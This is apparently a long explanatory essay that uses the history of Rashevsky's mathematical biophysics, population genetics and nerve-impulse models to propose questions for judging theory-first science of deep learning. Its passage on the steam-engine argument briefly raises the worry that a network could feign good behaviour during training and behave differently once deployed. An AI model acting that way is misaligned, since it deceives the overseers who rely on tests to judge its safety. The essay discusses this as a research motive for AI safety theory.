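# Lessons from mathematical biology for theory-first sciences of deep learning

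## What theory-first science is and how to judge it

Theory-first research derives consequences from general principles before, or without, close work with experiments. A well-documented example is the mathematical biology that the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky set out to build at the University of Chicago in the 1930s. He modelled it on theoretical physics, and the programme largely stalled. Two other mathematical theories in biology did much better: population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies change over generations, and the theory of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952.

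Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) have a similar ambition for artificial intelligence. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they propose a physics-like theory of how neural networks train, which they call learning mechanics, and list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among its goals. A funder, safety researcher or student deciding whether to back such a programme needs a way to tell early on whether it is making progress. The biological cases can help because their outcomes are known.

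### Neural networks, and why they are hard to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, to produce an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters.

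Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Engineers start from random values, run the network on a set of examples, and compute a single number, the loss L(θ), that measures how wrong the outputs are. They then lower the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

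Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, sets how far each step goes. For example, a toy network with one parameter might have the loss (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. If θ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first step moves θ to 0.6, the second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it gradually closer to 3. If η = 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, the second goes back to −1.32, and each later step lands farther from 3 than the one before. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training. Other hyperparameters include the network's width (how many units each layer has) and depth (how many layers it has).

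Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every parameter and gradient at every step of training, a freedom of measurement that is rare in other sciences. They attribute the difficulty of understanding deep learning to its complexity. Billions of parameters change together and affect one another, training depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters, and nobody has found a simple description of the data. So although the equation of motion is known exactly, no unified theory explains why training works as well as it does or what the finished network will do.

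Daniel Kunin, one of the paper's lead authors, explained to Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, how building a neural network differs from designing a bridge. Engineers design a bridge directly and can work out how each choice affects whether it falls, but they shape a neural network only indirectly, by choosing the data, architecture and learning rule used to train it.

### Theory before experiment and theory beside it

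Hodgkin and Huxley measured the currents in a nerve fibre and built their equations around the measurements, which is the opposite of a theory-first approach. When theory and experiment develop together in this way, a contrary result tends to expose a bad assumption fairly soon. A theory-first programme lacks that protection, but it is faster and cheaper. It also lets researchers reason about conditions that nobody has yet been able to create, which is part of its appeal to people who worry about AI systems more capable than today's.

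Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are, is about as pure an example of theory-first science as AI safety offers. Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* describes the field's methods as almost exclusively mathematical, although it studies a real-world phenomenon. Altair argues that researchers don't need to interact directly with reality because agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. But experiments might help researchers identify the right mathematical objects to study, which Altair concedes they are still working out.

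Learning mechanics is only partly theory-first. Some of its results start from first-principles mathematics, but others start from regularities that researchers noticed in trained networks. Simon and colleagues also tell newcomers to run experiments often.

"Top-down" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Applied to Rashevsky, it means working from general principles down to particular cases. Simon and colleagues use it to mean starting from observations and then looking for an explanation, and they call work from first principles "bottom-up".

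### Predictions, bounds and guarantees

A theory can offer three different things to someone concerned with safety. To illustrate the difference, suppose a compressed-air tank in a garage has a maximum allowable pressure of 10 bar.

An average-case prediction describes what typically happens, such as the pressure staying near 8 bar in normal use. It can be excellent and still give no information about the pressure when the pump's cut-off switch sticks.

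A worst-case bound is a limit that a quantity cannot exceed under any permitted input or condition. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires one for pressure vessels. Where a device limits the pressure in a vessel, a momentary surge may exceed the maximum allowable pressure by at most 10%, which for this tank means a limit of 11 bar. The engineer has to show that the safety valve can release air fast enough to keep the pressure within that limit even with the pump at full capacity.

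A safety guarantee is a claim that a specified harm stays below a specified level under stated conditions, with grounds that others can check. To guarantee that a tank won't burst, an engineer has to both bound the pressure inside it and find out how much pressure the steel withstands, usually with the help of a water-pressure test. The engineer also has to state the conditions: regular inspection, limited corrosion, and a valve that nobody has tampered with.

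Deep learning theory has mostly moved towards accurate average-case predictions and away from rigorous worst-case bounds, as Simon and colleagues describe. Classical learning theory did supply guarantees for simple systems, but neural networks perform far better than those results can explain, and a bound can be true but too loose to use. Favouring average-case predictions is reasonable for a young science, but a safety case needs more, because one rare input may cause harm and a hostile user can search for it.

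### The steam-engine argument

Some safety researchers want theory because they doubt that testing will be enough. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argued for theory using the history of the steam engine. (Singular learning theory, due to Sumio Watanabe, relates learning to the geometry of the set of near-optimal parameters.) Engineers improved the early engines by tinkering, and pushed them to pressures that nobody understood. In 1817 the boiler of a passenger steamboat exploded at Norwich, and a House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. In Hoogland's account, the deeper remedy came decades later with thermodynamics, the kinetic theory of gases, and the study of sudden transitions, which gave engineers an idea of when a mechanical system will rupture.

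Hoogland puts AI at the earlier stage of that story, comparing guardrails on a model to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release to pressure tests. Scaling laws, which describe empirically how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow, correspond to the early gas laws. They predict that performance will improve but are a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear or where a system will break.

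The more specific worry behind the analogy is that two networks can behave identically on all their training data and then differently in use, and that one of them might only be feigning good behaviour. Tests that resemble the training data cannot tell the two apart. Hoogland hopes a theory could do so by tracing how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure shapes behaviour. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that alignment, or making AI act as its developers intend, needs a theory of how training data affect a model, because most alignment techniques work by shaping those data.

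Simon and colleagues give more modest reasons. Governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI, and they will struggle to do so if nobody can describe it clearly. A theory could at least identify the variables that matter. It could also give a firmer foundation to mechanistic interpretability, which studies trained networks by finding the internal parts and processes that produce their behaviour. One objection is that AI systems will soon work out the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues reply in part that human oversight will still be necessary, and that a theory people can read would help the overseers.

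The history of steam only partly supports Hoogland, because thermodynamics would not have helped with either of the faults blamed for the deaths at Norwich. In July 1817 Mr Harvey, the member of Parliament who had called for the inquiry, told the House that eleven people had died there (Hoogland says ten). According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he blamed a badly built boiler and a person who "persisted in loading the safety valve", which means weighting it down and so stopping it from opening when it should.

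Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, reviewed the longer history of steam engines in a 1994 article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers quickly learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but they understood far less about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion affected it, and why it burst. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. A six-year experimental study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia addressed this problem directly, exposing errors in the popular theories of explosions and producing guidelines for building boilers.

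Even good knowledge took a long time to save lives. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, some thirty years after physicists had set out the laws of thermodynamics, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The society issued its first boiler code only in 1914. Britain had begun to enforce high standards earlier, and Leveson's article reports that boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. These figures aren't adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, but engineers in both countries had the same physics to draw on, so physics alone can hardly account for the difference.

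Leveson also saw value in theory, arguing ten years later in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that early safety valves and fusible plugs failed because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell fast once engineers had that understanding and effective procedures to go with it. The steam engine is therefore a fair argument for understanding the part that fails, but a much weaker one for theory in general, because for decades the best available theory concerned a different part of the machine.

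### Five questions

The five questions below are this reference's own tool, not an established test. The example for each question is a hypothetical engineer in 1840 who offers a mathematical theory of when boilers burst.

1. Can data correct the simplifications? A simplification is a deliberate departure from the real system that makes the mathematics tractable. The engineer might treat the boiler as a perfect cylinder of uniform iron. That does little harm if measurements on real boilers can show how much rivets and rust matter, and if the equations have somewhere to put the answer.

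2. Are the parameters measured independently? A free parameter is a number that the theory does not fix and that somebody must measure or fit. (It has nothing to do with the parameters inside a neural network.) In the boiler theory the strength of the iron is one. The engineer can pull strips of plate apart in a testing machine, or can pick whatever strength makes the theory agree with the boilers that have already burst. Only the testing machine gives an independent measurement, one that uses data other than the outcome the theory then has to predict. With enough numbers to adjust, a wrong theory will also fit.

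3. Has anyone tested a prediction that could have failed? "Boilers burst when the pressure is too high" cannot fail. "This boiler will burst between 140 and 160 pounds per square inch" can, and somebody can pump it up and see.

4. Is the domain of validity stated? This is the set of stated conditions within which tests have shown the theory's predictions to hold, perhaps new plate and clean water up to a certain temperature. Simon and colleagues make such candour one of their aims. They expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and they want the limits taught along with the theory.

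5. Does the predicted quantity bear on the harm, with a known error? A theory of the engine's efficiency passes no judgement on the boiler. A theory of bursting pressure does, but an inspector can set a valve by it only after learning whether it is usually right to within 5% or 50%. The question is an awkward one for learning mechanics, which by its proponents' own account stands farther than mechanistic interpretability does from the study of a model's goals and personality.

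The order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. For example, if the engineer has tuned the strength of the iron to fit past explosions, agreement with those explosions does not test the theory. The fifth question applies only to programmes that promise safety. A theory meant to explain why networks learn can succeed without addressing any harm, and a funder may have good reasons to fund it on those terms.

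Four searches found no published comparison of Rashevsky's programme with deep learning theory, so the comparison here is this report's own inference. The two share some history. According to *The dawn of mathematical biology* (2015), Rashevsky published a mathematical theory of conduction in nerves in the early 1930s and played a crucial part in the line of work that led to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's neural network model in 1943. Simon and colleagues trace deep learning theory back to the same model. This shared history does not make the programmes alike, so the comparison has to rest on how each dealt with simplifications, measurement and tests.

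## What Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics did and what its critics found

Rashevsky came to biology from industrial physics. He took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Kiev in 1919, emigrated soon afterwards, and in 1924 joined the research department of Westinghouse near Pittsburgh. There he worked on colloids, in which tiny particles or droplets of one substance are suspended in another. Colloidal droplets grow as they take in material, and they split when they reach a certain size. Rashevsky began to see a similarity between these splitting droplets and dividing cells, according to the historian Tara Abraham's *Nicolas Rashevsky’s Mathematical Biophysics* (2004). His student Robert Rosen recalled Rashevsky's story of asking a biologist at a party whether cells divided by the same mechanism. The biologist answered that nobody knew how cells divided, and nobody could know, because this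 was biology.

Rashevsky took that as a challenge. He read the physiological literature and did some informal laboratory work with an anatomist, but his papers on cell division contain no experiments of his own. In 1935, a year after he moved to the University of Chicago with Rockefeller money, he described his method in *Nature*. He argued that anyone who started with the real case in all its complexity would fail. The investigator should start with "abstract, over-simplified cases, which may even perhaps have no counterpart in reality", and add the complications later, as second, third and higher approximations.

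Physicists do often work like this. An astronomer can first calculate a planet's orbit as if only the sun pulled on it, and then add the pull of Jupiter. But the first calculation already gives positions to compare with observations, and the size of the error helps show which correction to add next. Rashevsky, by contrast, wrote in 1934 that contact with reality might come sooner or later without affecting the value of a mathematical investigation. Two years later he added that the interest of mathematical biophysics lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty". Abraham points out that theoretical physicists of the time also expected a theory to predict the results of new experiments, a goal that Rashevsky rarely mentioned.

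### The droplet model of the cell

Consider a droplet of radius r in a medium that contains a food substance. The food has concentration n₀ outside the droplet and a lower concentration n inside. It enters through the surface at a rate proportional to the surface area and to the difference in concentration:

inflow = 4πr²h(n₀ − n)

Here h is a constant that measures how easily food passes through the surface. Inside, a reaction converts the food into more of the droplet's own liquid, at a rate proportional to the volume and to the concentration:

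conversion = (4/3)πr³qn

The constant q measures the speed of the reaction. If the droplet grows slowly compared with these two processes, the food inside settles at the level where inflow and conversion balance. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = 3hn₀ / (3h + qr)

If, for example, h is 1 micrometre per second and q is 0.3 per second, the formula becomes n = 10n₀/(10 + r), with r in micrometres. A droplet of radius 10 then holds food at half the outside concentration, one of radius 20 at a third, and one of radius 90 at a tenth. Doubling the radius from 10 to 20 multiplies the volume by eight, but the food converted per second by only about 5.3. Food use goes from being nearly proportional to volume in very small droplets to nearly proportional to surface area in very large ones, so growth per unit volume slows as the droplet gets bigger.

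This is sensible, but it isn't yet a theory of division. Surface tension resists splitting, because two equal droplets have about 26% more surface than the single droplet they came from, so division needs a source of energy. Rashevsky looked for it in forces produced by the cell's own metabolism. In the version he presented at a congress in Copenhagen in 1936, he imagined a spherical cell pushed slightly out of shape. Depending on the reaction rate, the permeability of the surface, the speed of diffusion and the distribution of forces, the cell either becomes round again or grows more distorted. In the second case, a cell that has reached a critical size divides in two.

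The argument uses no measurements of real cells. The quantities h, q and n₀ are free parameters, and so is whatever sets the strength of the forces. To test the theory on a particular kind of cell, somebody would have to measure all of these in that cell, calculate the critical size, and compare it with the size at which such cells divide. Rashevsky knew that measurements of cells were becoming much better. *Physico-Mathematical Aspects of Cellular Multiplication and Development*, his paper for the 1934 symposium at the biological laboratory in Cold Spring Harbor, Long Island, opens with a list of them, including the viscosity of the protoplasm, the acidity of the cell and its electrical properties. Some of these had been guesswork ten years before.

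Physiologists in the 1920s and 1930s routinely discussed cells in terms of surface tension, osmosis and colloids, so the comparison with a droplet was not eccentric. Ralph Lillie, one of the Chicago scientists who reportedly helped bring Rashevsky there, had also likened the cell to a suspended oil droplet and connected division with changes in surface tension. Lillie, however, worked out what this implied for real eggs and tested it. He exposed sea-urchin eggs to diluted seawater, cyanide, salt solutions and heat at different stages of the division cycle, and recorded results such as the proportion that burst. Abraham finds that the two men had similar concepts but very different methods.

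### The two-factor theory of nerve

An electric current makes a nerve fire only if it is strong enough and lasts long enough. Physiologists had known since the 1890s that a shorter current must be stronger, and by 1933 several had proposed equations for the trade-off. Rashevsky added one based on two competing substances, probably ions, whose nature he left open. One excites the nerve and has concentration e; the other inhibits it and has concentration i. At rest e₀ is smaller than i₀, and the nerve fires when e catches up with i. A current I raises both concentrations, and each tends to return to its resting value:

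de/dt = KI − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = MI − m(i − i₀)

K, k, M and m are constants. The inhibiting substance responds much more slowly than the exciting one, so during a brief current i stays close to i₀ and only the first equation matters. For a constant current switched on at time zero, its solution is

e − e₀ = (KI/k)[1 − exp(−kt)]

The nerve fires when e reaches i₀. Substituting i₀ for e, and writing I₀ for k(i₀ − e₀)/K, gives 1 − exp(−kt) = I₀/I, which rearranges to

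kt = ln[I/(I − I₀)]

The time t grows without limit as I falls towards I₀, so I₀ is the weakest current that can excite the nerve. A current of 2I₀ must last until kt = ln 2, or about 0.69. A current of 1.1I₀ must last until kt is about 2.4, which is roughly three and a half times as long.

The formula fits real tissue well, but the physiologist Henry Blair had published the same relation a year earlier, with voltage in place of current. His 1932 paper, *Time-Intensity Relations for the Stimulation of Tissue by Electric Currents*, compared it with measurements by the French physiologist Louis Lapicque. These are the figures for a frog's thigh muscle. Blair used the first reading to fix k, which comes to about 670 per second in the notation above, and the minimum voltage is 2.2.

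| Duration (milliseconds) | Voltage needed, measured | Voltage needed, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Blair assumed a single excitatory process instead of two competing substances. The process grows in proportion to the voltage, decays in proportion to its own size, and triggers the tissue at a threshold. By 1907, Lapicque had reached an equivalent expression by treating the tissue as a leaky condenser, which stores electric charge while losing some of it. He abandoned the expression because it agreed poorly with his experiments, and Blair later corrected it with an extra constant. Rashevsky acknowledged that his equation was the same as Blair's. Since all three models give the same curve, measuring that curve could not show that Rashevsky's two substances existed.

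Rashevsky's second equation does add a result that Blair's single process, with a fixed threshold, cannot produce. A current that increases slowly enough never fires the nerve. If a steady current stays on, e eventually rises by KI/k and i by MI/m, and Rashevsky chose the constants so that the rise in i was at least as large as the rise in e. Inhibition therefore eventually catches up. Data on gradually rising currents could have distinguished the two theories, but Blair had remarked that nobody had suitable data.

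In 1936 the British physiologist Archibald Hill published a two-factor theory of his own. In Rashevsky's version the current acts on both factors. In Hill's it acts only on the first, and the second rises in response to the first. The two theories describe different processes in the nerve, but Franklin Offner (1937), in *Excitation Theories of Rashevsky and Hill*, showed that they give the same firing time when their constants are suitably related. Gaylord Young (1937), in *Note on Excitation Theories*, stressed that this holds for every current, whatever its duration and however it varies. Young, who was also at Chicago, considered a more general pair of equations in which each factor can influence the other. Every system of this kind has an equivalent of Rashevsky's type, so the extra complexity cannot improve the fit to the data. The general system has six constants, and two versions of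 it give identical firing times whenever four relations hold between their constants. Timing experiments therefore leave at least two of the six undetermined.

This was good theoretical work. It proved that the field's favourite experiment could not decide between the mechanisms, and that only another kind of evidence, such as direct measurements of the ions, could. Some of the work came from Rashevsky's own circle, and Young thanked Alvin Weinberg, one of Rashevsky's first students, for checking the calculations.

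Bernard Katz, a neurophysiologist who compared Hill's and Rashevsky's theories in 1939, saw little fundamental difference between them either. Abraham quotes him as saying that Hill's theory had an "extensive experimental study of its predictions", which Rashevsky's lacked.

### What the critics said

At Cold Spring Harbor in 1936, Rashevsky presented a formula for the speed of the nerve impulse that contained a measurable constant, k. Harry Grundfest of the Rockefeller Institute objected that the value of k might change with the type of stimulus and the arrangement of the experiment, which the theory did not seem to allow for. If k depends on the apparatus as well as on the nerve, a value measured in one experiment cannot safely be used to predict the results of another, which is the purpose of measuring it independently. Blair's own paper contains evidence of the same problem. The extra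 constant in his formula seemed to depend on the type of electrode, and in experiments with alternating current both K and k changed with the frequency, although single values worked over wide ranges.

Others complained about Rashevsky's knowledge of biology. In 1934 the physiologist W. J. V. Osterhout read one of Rashevsky's papers for Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, and reported that Rashevsky's ignorance of biology often led him into error. Osterhout objected especially to the claim that nature must act in a certain way, and thought it safer to use equations to point out possibilities worth investigating. But he was inclined to think Rashevsky's suggestions useful and favoured encouraging him, provided he worked with a competent biologist.

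The most penetrating criticism came from the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, whom Weaver asked for an assessment in 1936. He noticed that Rashevsky's derivations often reached points where several assumptions were possible. Rashevsky chose one either because some biological fact seemed to favour it or because it made the mathematics simplest. These choices became more frequent as the calculation went on, and Linderstrøm-Lang had the impression that "the regard for mathematical simplicity becomes more dominant". When a biological fact did guide the choice, it often came from a system much more complicated than the one the equations described.

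A derivation with ten such choices and only two options at each has 1,024 possible routes, and Rashevsky followed one. If the final result had disagreed with an experiment, nobody could have told which choice was to blame. Linderstrøm-Lang also found Rashevsky vague about the extra force he had introduced into the droplet, and unconvincing in deriving a formula for it. This gap is serious because the droplet needs some force to overcome its surface tension. A second assessor, the physical chemist John Warren Williams, thought these criticisms were valid and if anything too mild, though he too believed the models might lead to something.

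At the Copenhagen congress, the philosopher John Somerville argued more generally that restating a biological problem in mathematics does not solve it. At best, he said, it produces a hypothesis that experiments must then support or refute. The biophysicist Pierre Lecomte du Noüy, who had measured the surface tension of blood serum many times, told Rashevsky that his own hypothesis, published in 1926 and based on measurements, covered the same facts and more.

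Reviewers of Rashevsky's books made similar criticisms for over a decade. One wrote in 1939 that his treatments rested largely on assumptions that nobody could yet verify. Another held in 1949 that a theoretical science is useful only if it also predicts new relationships for experimenters to look for. In 1950 Robert Grenell, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, was fairly positive overall but felt that the work neither supplied the numbers biology lacked nor suggested directions for experimenters. None of them objected to mathematics itself, which physiologists already used a good deal, mostly to make predictions.

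Weinberg remained fond of Rashevsky but thought he had too many interests to see almost any one model through to a decisive test. Between 1939 and 1945 alone, Rashevsky published on cancer, the origin of life, the locomotion of snakes, the flight of birds and insects, visual aesthetics and the sizes of cities. Maya Shmailov (2016), in *Intellectual Pursuits of Nicolas Rashevsky*, counts more than 500 articles in a 45-year career. That is nearly one a month, and a proper test of one prediction about one kind of cell could easily have taken longer.

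### Rashevsky's replies

Rashevsky answered Somerville that his theory had unified a number of disconnected fragments of empirical knowledge. He conceded to Weaver that some of his work had weaknesses, but he "could not entirely agree" with Linderstrøm-Lang. His answer to Somerville has some force, because a theory that brings scattered facts under one set of equations is useful even before it predicts anything. But Rashevsky had many free parameters and assumptions he could adjust to fit the facts.

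Rashevsky gave a better answer in 1938, when he compared his predicted curves with experimental ones. His article *The relation of mathematical biophysics to experimental biology* covered cell respiration, the dependence of cell size on metabolism, cell division, streaming in the protoplasm, nerve excitation, the laws relating sensation to stimulus, and reactions to geometrical shapes. His 1940 book, *Advances and Applications of Mathematical Biology*, continued this work with easier mathematics and more data. In the preface he admitted that his earlier book had given far more prominence to theoretical foundations than to applications. Even favourable reviewers saw a good beginning but no decisive case for mathematics in biology.

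Biologists did test part of the cell theory. Rashevsky had developed an approximate method that described a dividing cell by its long and short diameters, both measurable under a microscope. In *The Rate of Elongation and Constriction of Dividing Sea-Urchin Eggs*, Buchsbaum and Williamson (1943) presented their measurements as a test of a mathematical theory of cell division. Rashevsky's enlarged 1948 edition of *Mathematical Biophysics* included data on the rates of elongation and constriction, which showed a relation that his theory had predicted. This result counts in his favour, but it is weaker evidence about what makes the cell divide, because the two rates describe how the shape changes, and quite different forces might change it in the same way.

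Rashevsky concluded that his physical models of separate processes could not explain what life is, because they left out the organism as a whole. In 1954 he turned to a new approach, relational biology, which studied how an organism's functions depend on one another rather than what the organism is made of. In Shmailov's account, his motto was now to "throw away the physics and keep the organization". Relational biology represented an organism as a graph, with points for functions such as taking in food, digesting it and moving about, and lines between the points to show which function depends on which. Rashevsky proposed that the graphs of all organisms could be derived from one or a few primordial graphs by a mathematical transformation.

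Shmailov describes this as a radical break with mechanism. Rashevsky was milder a few years later, writing that the relational approach was in no way a substitute for the physical one and that the two should supplement each other. He also claimed that the relational approach led to testable predictions. One, which he said had yet to be verified, was that some single-celled organisms must produce antibodies.

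That prediction is bold but hard to refute, because biologists could search a thousand species without success and the organism might still turn up in the next one. Rashevsky's nerve theory had at least predicted a time in milliseconds for a current of known strength. The relational theory was more general than his earlier work but gave experimenters much less to test.

### Faults in the models and faults in their use

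Rashevsky's droplet model left out the mechanism inside a cell that divides it, so better values of h and q could not have fixed the model. Later theories included such a mechanism. *Tension at the Surface of the Dividing Sea-Urchin Egg* (Yoneda and Dan, 1972) lists, among other candidates, an active expansion at the two ends of the cell, which pushes the furrow between them inward, and a ring around the furrow that contracts by itself. Rashevsky might have added such a ring to his equations if he had used observations of cells to decide which parts to include.

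The nerve model held up much better. Its equations are linear, and Rashevsky called them first approximations, since strong currents could drive the concentrations below zero. Experiments by Katz and by Alan Hodgkin in the late 1930s indicated another limit. Excitation decays exponentially after a weak shock, as the equation requires, but not after a shock that comes closer to making the nerve fire. The model therefore fails under specific conditions that experiments can identify, as a good simplification should. Within those limits, the model has lasted. *Chronaxie Measurements in Patterned Neuronal Cultures from Rat Hippocampus* (2015) derives the same curve from a membrane that charges like a capacitor, and describes the responses of a whole culture of neurons with two fitted parameters. A 2003 paper that models neurons in the hearing pathway still cites Rashevsky's *Outline of a physico-mathematical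 theory of excitation and inhibition* (1933).

The problems with the nerve theory came mostly from how Rashevsky used it. The theory did fit the strength–duration curve, but the fit supported no particular mechanism, and he left it to others to find experiments that might support one. He also tended to settle open questions by mathematical convenience and to move on to a new subject before anyone had tested his work on the last one. Starting from unrealistic cases was not in itself a mistake. The mathematician Vito Volterra did so in his work on predators and prey, but he then compared his results with reality and changed his starting assumptions where the two disagreed. According to Abraham, Volterra rejected models that data could not verify.

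Abraham attributes the resistance to Rashevsky to his having little contact with experimental biology and little interest in prediction. This fits Rashevsky's statements from 1934 to 1936 very well, but it fits the following decade less well, since he then collected data and compared them with his curves. Most of the theory was already in place by that time, though, and he was looking for experimental results that matched it, whereas Hill had developed theory and experiment together.

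Shmailov puts more weight on Rashevsky's position as an outsider and suggests that historians have been too quick to explain his failure. He was, after all, the first to attempt a mathematical biology covering all the life sciences, and others later made the field a success. His move from physics and his habit of crossing into one discipline after another antagonised biologists, but being an outsider cannot explain much by itself. Biologists found uses for the work of Volterra, who came from mechanics, and of Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics who had trained in mathematics and physical science. Shmailov's evidence also suggests a weakness in how Rashevsky responded to failure. He was quick to admit it and look for the reasons, but his remedies were sometimes grander than the theories they replaced.

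Abraham reports a third explanation from the historian Evelyn Fox Keller, who thought Rashevsky's collapse in 1953 and 1954 was most likely due to the discovery of the structure of DNA, which gave biologists a far more productive way of looking for fundamentals. The discovery may well have hurt his standing, although his university also cut his budget at about this time, and relational biology went against the direction of the field. But it does not explain the scientific objections, which Osterhout, Grundfest and Linderstrøm-Lang had all made by the end of 1936, more than sixteen years before the discovery.

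## How population genetics chose its simplifications

Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who founded population genetics in the 1920s and early 1930s, simplified as boldly as Rashevsky did. Their early equations describe an infinite population that mates at random, and represent an animal by little more than its genes. But the three men began from rules of inheritance that breeding experiments had already established, and anyone could estimate their main variable by counting animals. When a simplification was wrong, biologists could usually detect the error and correct for it within the same equations.

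### From Mendel's rules to an equation

A gene is a unit of inheritance that influences a trait, and alleles are its alternative versions. The peppered moth, for example, has a gene with one allele for black wings, A, and another for pale speckled wings, a. Each moth carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. A is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a moth black. The pale allele is recessive, so only moths with two copies of it are pale. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which other biologists rediscovered and confirmed from 1900, had shown that a parent passes on one of its two copies at random.

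Suppose that a fraction q of all the copies in a population are a, and the remaining fraction, p = 1 − q, are A. If the moths mate at random, producing an offspring is like drawing two copies from a very large bag. The chance of drawing A twice is p², the chance of drawing a twice is q², and the chance of drawing one of each, in either order, is 2pq:

AA : Aa : aa = p² : 2pq : q²

These are the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, which G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published independently in 1908. They let a naturalist estimate q from a simple count of moths. If 9% are pale, then q² = 0.09 and q = 0.3, so another 42% of the moths must be carrying a hidden pale allele. (Forensic scientists use the same proportions to estimate how often DNA profiles match by chance.)

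The share of allele a in the new generation is q² plus half of 2pq, which equals q(q + p), or q, since p + q = 1. Without selection or some other disturbance, the frequency stays the same. This result filled a gap that had troubled Darwin, as Rao and Nanjundiah (2010) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane, Ernst Mayr and the Beanbag Genetics Dispute*. Natural selection requires differences between individuals, and Mendelian inheritance preserves them. After 1900, students of evolution had split into rival camps, one following Mendel and the other Darwin, and the mathematics showed that the two theories were compatible.

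Selection enters through fitness, the average number of offspring that one type of individual leaves relative to another. Let black moths have a fitness of 1 and pale moths a fitness of 1 − s, so that s = 0.1 means that pale moths leave 10% fewer offspring. The contributions of the three types to the next generation are then p² : 2pq : q²(1 − s), which add up to 1 − sq². The copies of a come from half of the mixed group and all of the pale group. That makes pq + q²(1 − s), which simplifies to q(1 − sq). Dividing by the total gives the frequency of a in the next generation:

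q′ = q(1 − sq) / (1 − sq²)

In *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, Haldane (1924) worked through a case in which a quarter of the population shows the recessive trait and has half the normal fitness. The recessive allele's frequency q and the selection coefficient s are both 0.5, so the allele's frequency in the next generation, q′, is 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43. The recessive type therefore falls from 25% to 18.4% of the population in one generation.

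Selection hardly affects a recessive allele once it is rare, because nearly all its copies are in individuals that don't show the trait. If no recessive individual breeds, s = 1 and the equation becomes q′ = q/(1 + q). Starting from a half, q falls to a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on, so even with selection this strong, the recessive type takes about a thousand generations to fall to one in a million. Haldane remarked that breeders should therefore not be surprised when recessive oddities still turn up in domestic animals.

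### Haldane's estimate for the peppered moth

Naturalists first recorded the black moth in Manchester in 1848, and by the end of the century it had almost replaced the pale one there. Haldane wanted to know how strong selection must have been. He assumed that black moths made up at most 1% of the population in 1848 and at least 99% in 1898, with one generation a year. He had an approximate solution of the equation, which is most accurate when selection is slow:

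sn = uₙ − u₀ + ln(uₙ/u₀)

Here n is the number of generations and u is p/q, the ratio of black to pale alleles. At the start 99% of the moths are pale, so q is 0.995 and u₀ is about 0.005. At the end 1% are pale, so q is 0.1 and uₙ is 9. The formula gives about 16.5, and dividing by 50 generations gives s = 0.33. Pale moths then have a fitness of 0.67, so black moths leave 50% more offspring.

Haldane's arithmetic holds up well. His table gives 16.58 where the formula gives 16.48, but the coefficient is 0.33 either way. The approximation matters a little more. A calculation that applies the exact equation one generation at a time reaches 99% in 50 generations with s = 0.30. (Haldane counted 48.)

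The result depends much more on the assumed frequencies. If the black form had reached only 95% by 1898, the formula would give 0.20. The last few per cent take many generations because most of the remaining pale alleles are carried by black moths, where selection doesn't act on them. Cook and Turner (2020), in *Fifty per cent and all that*, rechecked the calculation and consider an advantage of 15–30% more plausible than 50%.

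The calculation also helped rule out a rival explanation, that something in the environment was turning pale alleles into black ones. For mutation to explain the speed of the change, one in every five recessives would have had to mutate. At that rate nobody could have bred a pure pale stock, but a breeder had done so by 1895.

But Haldane had fitted s to the rise of the black form, so the same rise could not test it. Testing it required independently measuring how well the two forms survived, and nobody attempted that for almost thirty years.

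### What field studies measured

The usual explanation for the change was that soot had darkened the trees and birds were finding the pale moths more easily. Kettlewell (1955), in *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*, tested this in a polluted wood near Birmingham. He marked and released 447 black males, 137 pale ones and 46 of an intermediate form, then recaptured 27.5% of the black moths and 13.0% of the pale ones in traps. Light traps and traps baited with females caught the forms in the same proportions, and he found no sign that pale moths wandered farther, so predation was the likely cause of the difference. He and his helpers also saw a robin and a hedge sparrow take the moths.

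Kettlewell repeated the experiment in 1955 and added a clean wood in Dorset. There he recaptured 12.5% of the pale moths and 6.3% of the black ones, compared with 25.0% and 52.3% in Birmingham (Majerus 2008, *Industrial Melanism in the Peppered Moth, Biston betularia*). The reversal is strong evidence, because a general weakness in pale moths would have shown up in both woods.

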